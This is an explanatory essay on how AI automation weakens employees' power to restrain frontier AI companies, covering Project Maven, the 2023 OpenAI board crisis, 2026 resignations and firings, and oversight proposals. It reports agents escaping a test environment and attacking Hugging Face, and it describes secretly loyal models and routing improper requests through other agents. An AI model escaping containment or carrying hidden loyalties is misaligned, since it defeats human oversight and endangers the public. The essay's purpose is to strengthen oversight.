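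Employees have less power to restrain a company's leader once AI can do their jobs, because a leader who can replace objectors immediately has little reason to bargain with them. The replacements may also be more obedient. An engineer's conscience, friends outside the company and fear of prison can all discourage them from following illegal orders, but developers could train an AI system to obey the head of the company even when the orders are illegal. They could also give it a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally for other users but serves one person when it matters. If the company sold that system to an army, or used it to train later models, the loyalty could spread to systems that nobody suspects.

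Davidson and colleagues also warn about exclusive access. Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, and the gap between internal and public models could grow if AI speeds up research. A few executives could then run huge numbers of copies of a system that nobody else has and use them for hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

Most decisions that employees might want to block are far less dramatic than a coup. Executives can skip a safety test if they can manage without the employees who object, even if they have no secretly loyal AI or large lead over their rivals.

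METR found that agents couldn't do the most significant parts of model training alone, so they can't yet replace the most important staff. How much leverage staff keep depends on whether agents multiply people's work or do it without them. Suppose half of a company's 100 researchers walk out. If agents have made each researcher ten times as productive, the company still loses half its labour, and by Greenblatt's formula progress slows by 32%, just as it would have without AI. But if agents do the work of another 900 researchers without direction, the walkout removes only 5% of the labour and slows progress by 3%. Staff could therefore keep their leverage through years of rising productivity, then lose it quickly once agents can work without them.

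The evidence on whether AI agents obey people is mixed. In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of this from Hugging Face days later, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General filed against the company. If someone relied on such agents to seize power, the agents might not hand it over.

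On the other hand, a developer can remove a model's refusals more easily than it can overcome a person's. In 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The legal researcher Charlie Bullock told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that Google has to remove any safeguards in the models that stop the government from doing something it wants to do. An engineer who objected to such a use could resign and explain why.

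Exclusive access to the best models is limited for now, because open-weight models are only months behind the best public ones and most of Anthropic's employees can use its internal models. But a company could end its staff's access overnight.

### Google gives way, then doesn't

Google's staff won their best-known victory in 2018, when they opposed Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April, about 4,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive to end the company's involvement. A dozen employees then resigned, according to Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018). The signatories made a business argument as well as a moral one, warning that the work could damage Google's "ability to compete for talent", according to Discover's *Google Decides Not to Renew a Military AI Contract*. On 1 June, Google told employees that it would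 not renew the contract.

Google could easily have replaced a dozen people. Its parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees, so even the 4,000 signatories were only about 5% of the staff. Executives were probably more worried about putting off researchers they hoped to hire, since few people could do leading AI research at the time.

The concession was also narrow. The Intercept (2018) reported that the work would continue until March 2019 and that Google hadn't ruled out other military AI contracts. Google then published principles pledging not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that pledge in February 2025.

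When news of the Gemini deal leaked in 2026, close to 600 employees signed a letter against it, a number that later grew to about 1,000. Google kept the deal. Laura Nolan, a former employee who had resigned over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened staff and that companies thought AI might be able to replace engineers. Google had also closed the internal social network and many of the internal mailing lists that had helped employees organize. A Google DeepMind researcher also said that automation was reducing headcounts across the industry and making resistance harder.

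But Alphabet now employs more than twice as many people as it did in 2018, so a shrinking workforce can't explain why its staff lost influence. Employees' influence probably depends more on whether a company fears losing them and whether they can organize. Those who objected to the Pentagon's terms also had fewer other employers to move to, because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms.

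Staff at OpenAI did somewhat better. Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees had signed a joint letter asking their companies to resist the military's demands, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI signed a deal anyway. After staff protests, a senior resignation and a customer boycott of ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The boycott makes it hard to tell how much the employees achieved by themselves.

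### The staff who defeated a board

OpenAI's employees had far more power in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman on a Friday. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned two days later.

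Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reports that several employees posted the same sentence online: "OpenAI is nothing without its people." This was close to literally true, because Microsoft was ready to hire them all, and if they had left, the board would have had 23 people and no quick way to rebuild. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that investors were also pressing for Altman's return, but the staff's threat to leave gave that pressure much of its force.

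The employees' threat to quit OpenAI in 2023 unless Sam Altman was reinstated is the strongest evidence that AI researchers can overrule the people who legally control their company, but it is poor evidence that they will use that power to make the company more cautious. The directors, whose job was to supervise the chief executive, had fired Altman partly because senior colleagues were concerned about his honesty and handling of safety. Many employees also held shares that they expected to sell soon at a high price, so they had much the same interests as the investors.

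In 2023, 747 OpenAI employees threatened to quit unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. If AI agents had been able to run the company, the board might have let those employees leave. Automation strengthens whoever can give orders to a company's agents. In a company with few staff, a board can therefore overrule a popular chief executive only if it can also revoke the executive's access to the agents.

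### Resignations and dismissals in 2026

Employee dissent grew in the summer of 2026, but the largest petition put little pressure on employers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic signed it, and OpenAI endorsed its aim in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no laboratory can slow down alone without falling behind. Employees who persuade only their own company to slow down may just help its competitors.

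On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left Anthropic and published a post accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that the post had 104 million views by the next day and that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with the warning. His agreement suggests that at least some senior staff there felt free to disagree in public.

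Four days after Coxon resigned, Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access to OpenAI. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes this as a response to safety concerns, which the attack on Hugging Face had already raised, so Coxon's resignation wasn't the only cause. Anthropic could easily spare one researcher, but Coxon had influence as a credible witness whom the public and lawmakers listened to. Even a small company can employ someone like that.

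About three weeks after Coxon's resignation, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He says he was told, only verbally and without details, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, says he was told that he talked too much to outside safety organizations. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI accused Wang of opening an executive's email. Wang said that she had received access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it.

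OpenAI fired three safety researchers but denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes a company statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside evaluators.

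OpenAI hasn't published the specific violations, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, whatever team they are on. But even if the dismissals were justified, colleagues who don't know which conversations broke the rules may avoid talking to evaluators at all.

California's lawsuit relies partly on quotes from current and former employees who warned of an irreversible loss of control over AI. The complaint alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety and answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. These claims are still untested in court, but they suggest why regulators need company insiders who are willing to talk.

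### The case for a smaller staff

A small team is easier to vet and can keep secrets better. Suppose each employee has a 0.1% chance per year of passing the model's weights to a criminal or a foreign government, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person does so is about 2% in a company of 20 and more than 99% in a company of 5,000. Large companies reduce this risk by limiting who can access the weights.

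The same arithmetic applies to whistleblowers. If the 0.1% is instead the chance that each employee reports a dangerous secret, the secret will almost certainly stay inside the small company but get out of the large one. Measures that stop thieves from leaking information can also stop honest employees from reporting a danger, unless the company gives them a separate way to report it.

Employees may also restrain a company less than one would expect from their numbers. They chose to work there, often own part of the company, and may believe that a competitor would be worse. The strongest dissenters are the most likely to leave, so each resignation on principle makes the staff slightly more compliant overall.

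Investors, customers and suppliers can also restrain a company that has few employees. Investors can withhold the next round of funding, and customers can leave. A cloud supplier has particular power over a start-up that rents all its chips, because it can shut down the work within hours. But suppliers and investors can have financial reasons not to act. Google supplies Mirendil's chips and has invested in it, so it would lose money by cutting the company off. All of these groups also have to find out that something is wrong before they can respond, and employees often matter most as the source of that information.

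### Safeguards that need fewer people

In 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies not to retaliate against people who publicly disclose risks after other channels have failed (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report something illegal, but a decision to train a dangerous model may not be illegal.

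California's SB 53 partly fills that gap. A frontier developer can't punish a protected employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the Act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards critics had wanted.

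A pretraining researcher like Coxon probably wouldn't qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protection. Korbak might have, but the law doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients, so talking to them probably isn't protected. California could extend the protection to all employees and contractors, and to reports made to approved auditors. This would help most at small companies, where safety may be nobody's official job. In August 2026, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

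Even a good whistleblower law works less well in a tiny company. If only six people knew a secret, the founder can probably guess who revealed it. If the founder works alone with AI agents, there are no employees for the law to protect.

Outside auditors can examine a company of any size, and the White House accord commits its six signatories to hiring them, but auditors depend on the company for access. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal records after the Hugging Face attack but called their investigation brief, and Anthropic's redactions weakened METR's later assessment. Auditors would be harder to obstruct if their contracts let them interview any employee in private and required the company to publicly announce when it ended their access. At a company with few staff, auditors would need to rely more on records.

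Automation could make oversight easier because a company can log every instruction it gives an agent, whereas a manager can tell a colleague to hide a test result without leaving a record. The log can restrain the company's leaders only if they can't edit it, so an auditor or the board should hold a copy. It should also cover instructions that agents give each other, because an executive could otherwise pass an improper request through another agent.

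Someone also has to read the log in time. If five people direct 1,000 agents, and each agent receives 20 instructions a day, a person who spends a minute on each instruction would need 333 hours to review one day's log. A model could pick out the 100 most worrying instructions for a person to check, which would take less than two hours. This model should preferably come from another developer, since a company that had given its own models a secret loyalty could have given the reviewing model the same loyalty. Logging also fails if someone copies the weights and runs them on other chips, so the company also has to control access to the weights.

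A company could also limit how many agents one person can direct. It might let any researcher run 50, but require a second person's approval for 5,000, or for any use of a model without its usual safeguards. The second person shouldn't report to the first. Requiring approval would slow some legitimate work, so the limits would have to be high enough that ordinary experiments don't need it.

Davidson and colleagues recommend related measures for the most powerful systems: rules against using AI to help with a coup, checks for secret loyalties, and shared access so that no small group has sole use of the strongest capabilities. In a company of five friends, requiring a second insider's approval adds little protection. An independent director or the cloud supplier could give the second approval instead, as long as the agents can't start without it.
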